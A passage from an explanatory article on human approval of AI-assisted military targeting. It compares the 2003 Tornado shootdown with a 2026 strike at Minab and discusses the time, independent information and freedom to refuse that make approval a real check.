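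The delay matters for future approvals as well as for accountability. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI could speed up the same error. He argued that armed forces cannot learn whether their tools help unless they check the results.

### When approval is a real check

For approval to stop mistakes, the person needs time, independent information and the freedom to refuse. The two cases failed in different ways.

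| Condition | Tornado, 2003 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About one minute | Unknown on the day, but roughly a decade had passed since the wall went up |
| Independent information | Missing, because of the faulty IFF, the missing codes and poor communications | Available in recent satellite pictures, but apparently not used |
| Freedom to refuse | Limited, because waiting might have cost the crew their lives | Unclear, though officials reportedly put speed before rechecking |

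How much time a person needs depends on what they have to check. A minute may be enough to ask a controller whether friendly aircraft are returning to base, but not to compare ten years of satellite pictures. Preparing targets in advance gives people more time, but the information can go out of date. Each approval therefore needs an expiry date, after which the software blocks the strike until someone looks at a recent picture. An override could require a commander's name and a written reason, because the reported warnings before Minab suggest that alerts are easy to ignore.

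Independent information has to come from a source that does not share the machine's mistake. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong because of old labels. A reviewer who sees only the same labels will probably approve all 20, and a second reviewer who reads the same file would add little. If recent pictures let the reviewer catch nine out of ten of the errors, two wrong targets remain. For an armed aircraft, independent information might come from another aircraft's radar or from an analyst who has watched the area.

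To be free to refuse an attack, operators need a way to reject it and need to know that a reasonable refusal won't damage their careers, even if the target later proves to have been valid. Commanders who measure success by the number of targets struck make refusal harder. Feldstein argues that American leaders confused speed and scale with victory in Iran. The person who approves an attack may also be legally responsible for it, so it would be unfair to deny them the power to stop it.

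This freedom also depends on the consequences of waiting. A Patriot crew facing a real anti-radiation missile might be dead within a minute, but a building can usually be struck the next day. Commaders may want to strike some buildings quickly on the first day of a war, to achieve surprise or to destroy air defences before they can shoot down an aircrew. These reasons apply to some targets far more than others, so commanders can set a slower pace for the rest.

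A fighter pilot directing uncrewed aircraft may have none of these advantages. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a pilot choosing quickly from a drone's list of targets might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly marked as a threat. The pilot might have only seconds to decide, see only the drone's data, and depend on its missiles for survival. In that situation, requiring the pilot to press a button adds little protection. The earlier decision to let the aircraft propose targets in that airspace matters more, because the commander who makes it has more time to check where airliners fly and to set limits that keep the weapons away from them.
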